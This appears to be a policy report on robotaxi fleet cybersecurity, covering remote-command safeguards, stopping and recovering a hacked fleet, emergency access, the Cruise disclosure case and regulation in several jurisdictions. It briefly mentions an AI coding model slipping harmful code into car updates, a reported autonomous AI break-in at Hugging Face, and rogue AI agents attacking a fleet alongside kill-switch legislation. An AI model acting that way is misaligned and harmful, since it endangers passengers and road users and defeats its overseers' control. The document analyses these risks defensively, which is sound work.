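| Refusing commands | The car can refuse guidance; Waymo tests this in every release | The car must grant direct control, and the speed limit is then 10 mph | The car won't act on guidance that conflicts with reality |
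| Separation | Steering, braking and maps isolated from wireless links (web page, about 2019) | Nobody outside the car can reach the driving controls (Senate testimony, February 2026) | No statement about the car's internal networks |
| Messages inside the car | No statement | No statement | No statement |
| Separate emergency brake | Redundant computers, sensors and software | No statement | No statement |
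| Link to remote staff | Encrypted, and each end proves its identity | Encrypted and authenticated | Encrypted, on a private wireless network |
| Signed and staged updates | No statement | No statement | No statement |
| Staff logins | Hardware security device; tools limited by training | Hardware security device for every connection | More than one proof of identity; approved people only |
| Release approval | Board of three executives (Senate testimony, February 2026) | No statement | No statement |
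| Outside review | TÜV SÜD audit, 2025 | Certificate for the ISO 21434 security standard | No security audit mentioned |

Outsiders have verified very little of this. TÜV SÜD's audit covered Waymo's remote assistance, including its cybersecurity according to Waymo, but did not test the whole car or the update system. Tesla's certificate concerns a standard for managing security risks in road vehicles. It is evidence of a sound process, but much weaker evidence that a skilled attacker would fail. Zoox operates under a federal exemption that expressly allows its remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements, but the exemption does not show that the service is secure.

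The best outside evidence on whether the cars would refuse a bad instruction is still the NTSB's finding about the school bus in Austin, which goes against the companies' broadest claims. It concerns one honest mistake by a Waymo agent, so it doesn't show how a Tesla or a Zoox would respond, or how any of the cars would handle a deliberate attack.

The evidence for the other defences, including the separation of the driving computers, the encryption and the login controls, comes only from the companies. Their claims are plausible, and lying to a senator would be risky, but a company can be honestly mistaken about whether its networks are separate. An official with time for only one request should ask for the results of the latest independent test in which the testers started inside the operator's network and tried to reach the update system.

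## Stopping a compromised fleet and getting it back

Waymo provides 3,000 paid rides an hour. If rides average 15 minutes, about 750 of its cars have passengers at any moment, so an operator that discovers a break-in has to act with people on board. The operator could order every car to stop, but an intruder could send the same order. The operator therefore has to decide beforehand who may send it, how the cars will carry it out, and when a milder measure is enough.

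### Noticing the problem and deciding who acts

Deciding to stop a fleet can take hours even when nobody is hiding anything, as the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 showed. Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi companies to carry paying passengers. Traffic signals began failing around noon. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started calling some cars back because its own buildings had lost power. Requests for remote assistance rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and announced the suspension publicly more than an hour later.

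Waymo has since added an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dead traffic signals. That should catch another power cut, but an intruder who sends cars to false addresses would not trigger it. To detect intruders, the operator needs alerts for other signs, such as many empty cars heading to one street, a car installing software that nobody scheduled, or a fleet-wide order that no one on duty gave.

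Waymo has incident managers on duty day and night and more than 100 specialists on call. An assessor should find out whether the manager on duty can stop the cars without waiting for an executive. In the earlier example of a malicious update sent to every car, the fleet would have seven or eight serious crashes a minute, so a 15-minute delay in reaching an executive would lead to about 112 more.

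Officials can order an operator to act but can't command its cars directly. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can declare a temporary "do not enter" zone, and the operator then has two minutes to direct its cars out. The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, speed or location. The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026).

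Going through the operator to stop a fleet takes longer, but giving every city's emergency centre its own stop switch would be worse, because intruders would have many more places to steal access to one.

### The stop order as a weapon

The closest real case to a hostile stop order appears to have been an accident. On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. At least 100 cars stopped, according to a traffic officer cited by The Express Tribune (2026). Police suspected a system failure, and Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the failure triggered the cars' safety stops. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped cars.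 China then suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

An intruder who could make cars stop in their lanes could cause the same scene without changing the driving program. The damage an intruder could do with a stop command therefore depends on what it makes the cars do.

| Response | What has to work | Main drawback |
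|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | The brakes, and whatever carries the order to them | Cars block lanes, and other vehicles may hit them |
| Pull over | The driving program, and a free space at the roadside | Takes longer, and an altered program may ignore the order |
| Finish the trip without a connection | The driving program, the stored map and a genuine destination | The car can't ask for help or learn of a new road closure |
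| Close off an area | The link to the cars and the driving program | Doesn't help if the cars themselves are dangerous |

If an attacker steals the update key but no car has installed anything since the theft, the fleet's software is still sound and the cars can finish their trips. The operator's urgent task is to make the cars reject new software until it has replaced the key. If some cars have installed a suspect version, those cars should pull over while the rest carry on. The operator can usually tell them apart from its record of the software on each car, though a hacked car could send a false report.

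Stopping the cars immediately makes sense when they are already hitting things. But a stop order is least reliable then, because the intruder's version of the driving program may not carry it out. The order has to reach the brakes without passing through that program, for example through the separate emergency brake described earlier. Without such a path, the operator has to send people to the cars.

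If the network is lost, no order can reach the cars, so engineers have to decide in advance what the cars will do. Finishing the trip is usually best if the car can manage without help, but it needs a time limit because the car can't receive updates about new emergency zones. If every car pulled over the moment it lost contact, anyone who could jam or overload the network could stop the whole fleet without stealing a key.

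If operators suspect an intruder in the dispatch system, the cars may have sound software but false destinations. Cars with passengers can finish their trips if the rider confirms the address on the screen. Empty cars should pull over and ignore new orders. Closing off an area also helps, because it can keep cars away from a hospital the intruder is trying to block. But if the closure goes through the dispatch servers, the intruder may be able to cancel it or close other streets.

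Someone could also forge the command that sets an emergency zone. With two minutes to respond, an operator has little time to phone the fire department and check, so the message needs a digital signature that software can verify.

#### Guarding the order

Besides the two-person approval that any fleet-wide order needs, the stop order should have its own key, separate from dispatch. Limiting how fast the order spreads would also help against abuse, but it would slow a real emergency stop. If no more than 5% of the fleet could stop each minute, a false order that staff spotted after two minutes would have stopped about 450 cars instead of 4,488. In a real emergency, though, the last cars would keep driving for 20 minutes. With the malicious update from the earlier example, that delay would lead to about 75 serious crashes that an instant stop would have prevented.

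The operator can get most of the benefit of both by having two orders. The first tells cars to pull over where there is room, and there is no limit on how fast it can be sent. It does limited harm if someone steals it. The second stops cars in their lanes. The operator should keep it for cars that are already causing collisions, apply it only to the software version or district involved, and let it expire unless someone renews it.

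### What a car does without a connection

Waymo's cars have a backup mobile connection. In its application to test driverless cars in California, Waymo (2018) wrote that each car runs thousands of checks on its systems every second. A car's response to a fault depends on the type of road, the traffic and how much has failed. A car that has lost only its link to remote staff can still sense its surroundings and steer, so it has time to look for a good place to stop.

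According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), the car chooses where to stop in much the same way as it chooses where to drop off a passenger. It combines what its sensors detect, such as an open kerb or a nearby cyclist, with its stored map, and weighs parking laws, the rider's convenience and the effect on traffic. This works well for one car, but if 300 cars look for a space in the same district, the first will fill the kerb and later ones will have to drive further or stop somewhere worse.

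Random delays can reduce the crowding. Suppose each disconnected car picks a random moment in the next 20 minutes to start pulling over, and cancels the stop if the connection returns first. A five-minute outage would then stop about a quarter of the cars instead of all of them. An outage of 20 minutes or more would still stop them all, but spread over 20 minutes.

### What riders can do

A Waymo passenger can press a "Pull over" button on the screen or in the app. Passengers can also call support, which typically answers within 60 seconds, or dial 911 from the app. If the car can't continue, Waymo advises them to stay seated with their belts on, but they may get out if they think that is safer.

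In Wuhan the doors opened, but some passengers stayed inside because of the traffic. A man named Lu told City News Service that he spent nearly two hours in the middle of a ring road as lorries passed on both sides, and that his calls to the in-car emergency line kept getting cut off (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). An operator should therefore run its rider phone line on separate systems from the fleet servers, with enough staff to handle hundreds of calls at once.

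Passengers in a stopped car can be in danger from people outside it. In January 2026 a man in San Francisco attacked a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers. He punched the windows for six minutes and shouted at the passengers for "giving money to a robot", according to SFist, which summarised a New York Times report. The car would not drive with a person so close, and nobody could override it. Support staff told the passengers to stay inside. The car left once the attacker had moved far enough away, and the police arrived later.

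Fulop argued that a company can't have a policy of leaving passengers trapped. A human driver might have edged forward and made the man jump aside. But an override that lets a car push towards a person would be one of the most dangerous things an intruder could steal, because it would remove the safeguard that has kept accidental faults fairly harmless. Staff have better remedies that keep this safeguard, such as calling the police at once, using the outside speakers, and suggesting a path backwards if the road behind is clear. The Public Utilities Commission already requires operators to plan for hostile people outside the car, so a city can ask to see how staff would handle a case like Fulop's.

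Not every passenger in that position wants a human driver. In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo and tried to open its doors. The passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, said he felt safer than he would have with a driver, who might have panicked and told him to hand over his phone.

### What police and firefighters can do

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) tells emergency crews how to keep one of its Jaguars still. The car will not drive itself if a door is open, an airbag has deployed, the car is in Park or the parking brake is on. But while the car is in self-driving mode, nobody can set Park or the parking brake by hand, or turn the car off with the power button. To switch to manual mode, the crew must call Waymo, using a hotline or a button on the steering wheel, and ask staff to authorise it.

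Without Waymo's help, the simplest step is to open a door and leave it open. If the doors are locked and the crew needs to get in immediately, the guide says to break a window. Trained crews can also cut the car's 12-volt power.

These steps suit a single broken-down car and an honest operator. In a break-in, the intruder may control the system that authorises manual mode, or the hotline may be too busy. California requires operators to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, but staff must then release each car. If each car took a five-minute call and ten staff were on duty, releasing 100 cars would take 50 minutes. The open-door rule might also fail if the driving program enforces it, because an intruder could remove the rule. Cities should ask which computer enforces it and whether crews can put a car in manual mode when Waymo's servers are down.

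Making manual mode easier to reach would also create a risk, since thieves could pose as firefighters. But that risk affects one car at a time, so equipping emergency vehicles with a physical key or code that works without the servers is probably worth it.

Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 emergency workers at over 150 agencies, and that emergency crews moved two of its cars by hand during the power cut.

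### Cutting off the intruder

The operator has to cut off the intruder's access while keeping its own. If it disconnects the fleet servers altogether, every car loses its connection and eventually pulls over, and the operator can no longer assist the cars remotely or track where they are.

Shutting off one function at a time is better than disconnecting everything at once. The operator can freeze software updates and map changes first, since cars can drive for a while without either. It can then cancel the logins of staff and AI agents and issue new ones, starting with the accounts that can reach the whole fleet. If the intruder is in dispatch, the operator should stop taking new orders but keep the voice link to passengers. It should take the cars off the road and then disconnect everything only if it can't separate these functions.

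All this needs staff whose own tools still work. Missy Cummings, of George Mason University, argues that federal rules should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to LexisNexis' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*. She and Philip Koopman also want extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. A backup centre helps against a break-in only if its logins and servers are separate from the main centre's, because the intruder would otherwise be in both.

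### Clearing the streets

The time needed to collect stalled cars is roughly

T = *N* × *m* / *c*

where *N* is the number of cars that need a crew, *m* is the minutes each car takes, including travel, and *c* is the number of crews.

The power cut gives a value for *N*. Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Under the regulator's definition, they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help, though Waymo says the count includes ordinary traffic delays. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, so crews collected cars after at most 63 stops, including some cars that had parked out of the way.

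No operator publishes how many crews it has or how long they take to recover a car. The crew at the closed San Francisco freeway ramp in 2024 averaged five minutes a car, but those six cars were all in one place. The table uses assumed times of 30 minutes a car when the cars are scattered and 60 if each one needs a flatbed truck, which Waymo recommends for towing.

| Cars needing a crew | Minutes per car | With 20 crews | With 60 crews |
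|---|---|---|---|
| 63, as in the power cut | 30 | 1.6 hours | 32 minutes |
| 300, a quarter of the Bay Area fleet | 30 | 7.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 1,200, the whole Bay Area fleet | 30 | 30 hours | 10 hours |
| 1,200, all by flatbed | 60 | 60 hours | 20 hours |

The gap between the first row and the others reflects the main difference between an accident and an attack. After the power cut, Waymo still trusted its driving program, so nearly all the cars could leave by themselves. If an intruder may have altered the program, the operator can't safely tell the cars to drive home.

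The estimates could easily be too low, because stalled cars cause traffic jams that slow the crews. Doubling the minutes per car doubles the total. Crews can still reopen the streets much sooner by starting with cars that block lanes, trolley tracks or hospital entrances. When Waymo applied to expand to San Diego, the city's transit agency objected, citing the danger to its trolleys. California Public Utilities Commission staff approved the expansion in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), ruling that this objection fell outside their review and that road safety was the DMV's responsibility.

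Crews should also disable each car before working around it. In 2021, a stranded Waymo in Arizona with a passenger inside suddenly drove away from the roadside worker who had come to help, according to the AI Incident Database.

### Telling regulators: the Cruise case

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. To make the car safe, its program then tried to pull over, as it would after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet trapped underneath, which made her injuries worse.

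Cruise met regulators the next day. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate later found that staff already knew about the dragging but didn't mention it. They played a video and expected regulators to see the dragging for themselves, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted at the time that it had shown the full video.

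On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later. General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024. The crash alone might have led to a temporary suspension, but the facts Cruise left out gave regulators reason to doubt everything else it told them.

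An operator responding to a break-in can state what it knows, what it doesn't, and when it will report again, even if it is unsure what happened or the intruder may be reading its messages. It should describe the worst known fact in words instead of leaving officials to find it in a file. California now requires details of an incident within 72 hours, or 24 hours for serious cases marked for priority review, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

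Waymo's disclosure after the power cut was slow but became fairly detailed. On January 9, 2026, its representative told the Public Utilities Commission of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company claimed its data on stoppages were confidential. It released the count of 1,593 stops three weeks later, 41 days after the event. It has not said how many emergency vehicles its cars obstructed, which is a different count from the two cars that crews moved by hand.

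### Restoring the service

Recovering from a break-in would take longer than the day Waymo needed after the power cut, because the operator would have to show that the intruder is gone and that the cars' software is genuine.

The operator should replace the stolen keys, then reinstall the software on every affected car from a copy the intruder could not have reached. A few days without incident don't show that a car is safe, because harmful code can be set to run on a chosen date. If the intruder may have altered the part of the car that checks updates, a wireless reinstallation can't be trusted, because the car could report success without changing anything. Technicians would then have to connect to each car at a depot. If each car took an hour and 100 technicians were always working, 4,488 cars would take about 45 hours, plus the time needed to collect them.

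The first cars back on the road should run without passengers, on quiet streets and in small numbers, while someone outside the company checks that their software matches the approved copy. The operator can then add cars in stages. It should preserve the old servers' records so investigators can work out how the intruder got in, because reopening the service with the same weakness would leave it open to a second attack.

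## What the law requires and who checks it

After a break-in, an operator would have to persuade regulators that its cars were safe again. Whether a regulator would have checked its cybersecurity beforehand depends mostly on where it operates. In Europe, a government authority has to approve a car model before anyone can sell it, and since July 2024 the EU has required cybersecurity approval for every new car. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the government acts when it finds a defect.

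### The UN rules on security and updates

UN Regulation 155 applies to vehicle manufacturers in the EU, Japan and the other countries that have adopted it. Under *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), the approval authority assesses the manufacturer before it assesses the car.

The manufacturer has to show that it can find security risks, test for them, monitor cars after sale, respond to attacks and manage its suppliers. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. For each model, the manufacturer then submits a description of its protections, its test results and a risk assessment that covers every threat listed in the regulation's annex. The authority checks the documents and tests some of the protections on a real car, concentrating on the risks the manufacturer rated high.

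A European authority must refuse approval if it doesn't receive enough information, and it must keep trade secrets confidential. Waymo withheld its system boundaries from Senator Markey as confidential. A company that did the same to a European authority could lose its approval.

After approval, the manufacturer reports at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. If the reports or the manufacturer's response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), a public document from the Italian Ministry of Sustainable Infrastructure and Mobility, describes how Italy carries out both assessments.

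The threat list covers most of the ways into a fleet, including staff who abuse their access to servers and thieves who steal the keys for signing updates. It also covers software that someone corrupts before it enters an otherwise sound update process, which is how a harmful change by an AI coding model would reach the cars. The protection listed against that threat is a secure update procedure, which would deliver the corrupted software unchanged. If the listed protection isn't sufficient, the manufacturer must find a better one, so a lot depends on whether the authority notices the gap. The regulation also says only that manufacturers "should" consider measures to detect forged messages inside the car.

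The biggest gap for robotaxis is that the duties fall on the vehicle manufacturer. A taxi company that buys approved cars and dispatches them from its own servers has none, although the manufacturer's risk assessment has to consider outside systems that the car interacts with. It is also unsettled how long the manufacturer's duties last. A document listed by GlobalAutoRegs contains a request to the UN working party for the legal basis of requirements that continue after a model goes out of production, and robotaxis may stay in service long after that.

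#### What an auditor looks for

Most manufacturers prepare for the audit with ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard for vehicle security. Its central method is a threat analysis and risk assessment. For an order that stops a car, engineers would go through these steps:

1. Name what needs protecting, in this case the stop order.
2. Describe the damage if someone forges it, such as a car halting in a fast lane.
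3. Rate the impact on road users' safety, money, use of the vehicle and privacy.
4. Trace the ways an attacker could forge the order, and rate how feasible each one is.
5. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
6. Decide whether to remove the risk, reduce it, share it or accept it.

The auditor checks that the company repeats this analysis regularly and applies the resulting security goals to the product, according to UL Solutions' *UNECE Automotive Cybersecurity Compliance Requirements*. The standard doesn't prescribe particular technology, so two certified companies can have very different defences.

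The ratings also suit fleets poorly, because an attack that could kill one person already gets the top safety rating. One that could kill hundreds can't score higher unless the company's own method accounts for scale. An official reading such an analysis should ask whether the engineers rated the stop order for one car or for the whole fleet.

UN Regulation 156, on software updates, requires the manufacturer to know which software each car runs, protect updates from tampering, check whether an update affects an approved feature and keep the car safe if an installation fails. An auditor examines the update process, and the certificate is valid for three years, according to UL Solutions. The regulation doesn't require an operator to release updates in stages or to divide the signing keys among several people.

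The United States has not adopted either regulation, but Waymo will have to deal with them if it goes ahead with its plans for Germany and Japan.

### Federal rules in the United States

No federal safety standard for vehicles covers hacking. NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles*, last updated in 2022, is voluntary. No federal agency has to examine a robotaxi's security before it carries passengers.

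NHTSA's main powers apply once vehicles are on the road. Its crash-reporting order, amended in June 2025, requires operators to report serious crashes within five days and minor ones monthly. The order does not cover break-ins that cause no crash. If hackers stopped a hundred cars in traffic, as the failure in Wuhan did, without causing a crash, the order would not require the operator to report it.

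A security flaw can also be a safety defect, as in the Jeep recall of 2015. A manufacturer that decides it has a safety defect must remedy it free of charge and notify NHTSA within five working days. The company usually makes that decision itself, because it knows about the flaw first. NHTSA can also investigate, order a recall and demand data, as it did over the school buses. These powers are strong against a fault that leaves evidence on the road, but much less effective against an intruder who has got into the update system and hasn't used it yet.

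### California

Outside California, the rules vary widely and are often limited. Carrier Atlas, a trucking site, calls California's framework more prescriptive than those of at least 26 other states that have embraced testing. Hong reports that Arizona has added security planning to its policies on driverless cars, while the debate over robotaxis in New York City has been about taxi drivers' jobs and has left out security.

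California's DMV adopted new rules in April 2026. The California Assembly Transportation Committee called them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018.

#### Proving security

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company that wants to carry the public to certify that its cars meet current industry standards for resisting, detecting and responding to cyber-attacks, intrusions and false commands. CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) already described a requirement in nearly the same words. Hong writes that the state's rules require companies to comply with federal security guidance, but this certification refers only to "appropriate and applicable" industry standards without naming any.

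The new part is the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk. It must now cover cybersecurity and AI safety, and the DMV may consult outside experts when reviewing it. This is the nearest American equivalent of a security check before the cars go into service, but it may not be demanding. The definition in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an effective method for managing security but doesn't list a penetration test. The company may describe its method through its goals and the foundations of its approach.

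The permit doesn't expire. A company must submit an updated safety case when it wants to drive in a new area, on a new type of road or with a new vehicle model, or to raise its top speed by more than 15 mph. Rewriting the driving program or moving the fleet servers to another supplier doesn't trigger a review by itself. Waymo expands often, so the DMV should regularly see new evidence from it, but a company that stays within its territory might never have to file again.

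#### Remote staff and emergency crews

A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence and training for each type of request. The operator must record where the licence was issued, but the section on assistants doesn't require an American licence or a background check. People who drive cars remotely must meet stricter conditions, including having no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years.

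Every remote assistant must be able to immobilise a car and to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path. Firefighters may need this, but it also means an intruder at an assistant's desk could stop cars in traffic. The rules for assistants don't limit how many cars one assistant may stop, so an operator would have to add that limit itself.

The emergency zones create a similar problem. Dispatchers, police officers and firefighters can send the message directing a fleet to leave an area, and they may use any "commonly available communication methods". The rules don't specify how an operator should verify the sender. But operators have 30 business days to set up each official who wants to use the system, and could issue secure credentials then.

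#### Reports and penalties

California permit holders must now report each car's driverless miles every quarter, which will help outsiders calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. They must also file their federal crash reports with the state. The California DMV wrote the June 2025 version of the federal reporting order into its own rule, so companies would still have to report crashes to the state if the federal government cancelled the order.

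Another quarterly report covers cars that stop in a traffic lane and can't leave without a driver or a recovery crew. Most of the stoppages in the San Francisco power cut wouldn't appear in it, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves.

California's rules for robotaxis contain no separate duty to report a computer break-in. The DMV can demand information when it learns of an incident, even from social media, and can suspend a company that doesn't answer. But it has to learn of the incident first, and a signing key can be stolen without any public sign. General data-breach laws may require a company to notify riders if a thief takes certain kinds of personal data, but they don't cover someone taking control of the cars.

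Police can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the notice starts the 72-hour reporting period mentioned earlier, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, Koopman argued that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company and that the important part is what happens afterwards.

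The DMV's power to suspend permits is much more serious. The department normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if the cars are an imminent hazard or the company has misrepresented their safety. It can also immediately suspend cars with an open federal recall of their driving system. Waymo's November recall covers its whole driverless fleet, so it appears to give the DMV grounds to stop every Waymo in the state while the recall stays open. The DMV has barred them only from freeways. A company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but an immediate suspension stays in force in the meantime.

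### Chinese and Russian vehicle software

The Commerce Department's connected vehicle rule, in force since March 2025, is the only federal rule aimed directly at who could have tampered with a car. It bans certain automated driving software, and certain systems that connect a car to outside networks, from companies with ties to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the connection hardware ban with model year 2030. Manufacturers and importers must declare to the department that they comply.

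Waymo writes its own driving software, so the part of the rule on driving software poses little difficulty for its Zeekr-built vans. The connection system needs more attention, because if a van arrives from Ningbo with a modem that runs on Chinese software, Waymo has to replace both. Zeekr's Chinese ownership also matters, because the rule restricts Chinese-controlled manufacturers from selling new connected cars in the United States even if the covered parts come from elsewhere. A base vehicle that arrives without a connection system and gets one in Arizona is a different case from a finished connected car. Waymo should be able to show an official the declarations or legal advice it relies on.

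The rule doesn't cover the electronics that run the motor, brakes and steering unless they are part of the driving or connection system. It therefore provides no check for hidden functions in the brake controller, though it makes it harder for a foreign state to send the van a command. It also doesn't cover older cars.

### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places duties on the company that runs the service as well as the one that makes the car. Ministers may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and a named company must take responsibility for how it drives. Where nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. A robotaxi service can also apply for a passenger permit lasting up to five years. Ministers must consult the emergency services before granting a permit, and in London they also need the consent of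 Transport for London.

The penalties include fines and the loss of authorisation, and a company that gives false safety information, or withholds it, commits a crime. That would strongly deter the kind of omission that led to Cruise losing its Californian permits. But the Act leaves most of the detail on security to later regulations. The government was aiming for passenger pilots from spring 2026 and the full system in the second half of 2027. Britain's approval authority for Regulation 155 is the Vehicle Certification Agency, and approval relies on audits, according to *UN ECE R155 Executive Summary*.

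China has its own compulsory standards for vehicle security (GB 44495) and software updates (GB 44496). They have applied to new models since January 2026 and will apply to existing ones from 2028. The industry ministry decides which models may go on sale, and manufacturers must file wireless updates with the authorities before sending them out.

China's transport ministry also regulates the taxi service itself. Its 2023 trial guidelines call for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. A Chinese fleet of 3,000 would need at least 1,000 officers on duty, whereas Waymo had about 70 people on duty in February. Having more officers improves supervision and shortens queues in a power cut, but each officer also has a login that someone could steal.

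### Bills before Congress

In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have required every maker of automated vehicles to have a written security plan, including limits on access to the driving controls. The Senate never passed the bill.

In February 2026, a House subcommittee considered a new SELF DRIVE Act from Representative Bob Latta of Ohio. The bill would require companies to keep a safety case and would limit states' power to set their own standards for driving systems. Its effect on security would depend on whether the federal safety case requirement was stricter than California's or replaced it with a weaker one. At a Senate hearing that month, members of both parties called for federal rules, SecureWorld reported.

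The AI Kill Switch Act would require AI developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, according to The Western Journal's *Concerns Mount as Powerful AI Model Commits Autonomous Hack*. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Lieu said the government also needs clear authority to shut down rogue models.

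The bill's shutdown requirement could help if an AI agent were attacking a fleet, because the agent's developer could switch it off. It would not stop a human intruder, or an agent running on hijacked computers that the developer doesn't control. If the bill's definition of an AI system included driving programs, operators would also have to build a shutdown command for their cars, and an intruder could steal access to it. The bill was evidently written with general AI models in mind, so this effect would probably be unintentional.

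None of these proposals is mainly about a compromised vehicle fleet. Both chambers would still have to approve each one, and an official should check Congress's own record for later amendments and votes.

### Approve the cars first, or recall them later?

Louay Abdelkader of QNX, which could gain from stricter rules, wants lawmakers to treat security as they eventually treated airbags. By Hong's account, airbags took about 30 years to go from invention to a federal requirement. Abdelkader argues that lawmakers should build on existing rules instead of waiting for an attack to expose a weakness.

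The strongest argument for compulsory certification is that recalls depend on warning signs. Waymo's cars drove past school buses for weeks before the company corrected them, and the regulator could count incidents, demand data and judge the remedy. An attacker may give no warning, and the malicious update in the earlier example would do its harm within an hour, before any recall could begin. A certifier can also see confidential designs that a company won't show to a senator or a city.

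The case for leaving security to the company rests partly on speed. A company that released new software every month would release 36 versions during the three years a certificate lasts. It would have to tell the authority about changes that affected its approval, but nobody would test each version. The company knows its system best, can repair it within days and would face the lawsuits and lost permits after an attack. If every security fix needed official approval, cars would stay vulnerable for longer. Certification can also give false comfort. Regulation 155 was already compulsory for new cars in the EU when Cariad exposed the locations of Volkswagen group cars in late 2024.

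The Cariad leak involved data, not control of the cars, and nobody knows how many other mistakes the audits caught. The two sides disagree mainly about whether an outside assessor finds weaknesses that a motivated company would miss. For ordinary defects, the American system has worked reasonably well, since most of Waymo's repairs reached the whole fleet before the recall notice went out. The system is weakest where one mistake can affect every car at once, so the case for an outside check is strongest for the update system and the fleet servers, and much weaker for the approval of each new release. A duty to report break-ins would be a small burden on companies, and neither side's argument gives a good reason to oppose it.

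### Duties by jurisdiction

| Jurisdiction | What the company must prove about security | Who checks, and how often | If it fails | Main gap for a robotaxi fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and other countries using UN Regulations 155 and 156 | A working security process, a full risk assessment for each model and a sound update process | National approval authority, before sale; certificates last up to three years, with a yearly security report | Refusal or withdrawal of approval | Duties fall on the manufacturer, not on a separate operator |
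| United States, NHTSA | Nothing before service begins; security advice is voluntary | NHTSA, after a crash, complaint or defect report | Investigation, recall, fines | No duty to report a break-in without a crash or a safety defect |
| United States, Commerce Department | No banned Chinese or Russian driving software or connection systems | Commerce, through company declarations | Fines or prosecution | Doesn't test security or cover ordinary brake and steering electronics |
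| California | A signed certification and a safety case that covers security | DMV, at the first application and at each expansion; the permit doesn't expire | Restriction or suspension, immediately if there is an imminent hazard | No required penetration test and no separate duty to report a break-in |
| Britain | Safe and legal driving; most security detail awaits regulations | Transport ministers and their agencies; passenger permits last up to five years | Fines, loss of authorisation, prosecution for false safety information | The full system was not due until late 2027 |
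| China | Compliance with compulsory security and update standards | Industry ministry before sale, with a filing for wireless updates | Refusal of approval, recall, suspended licences | More remote staff means more logins to protect |
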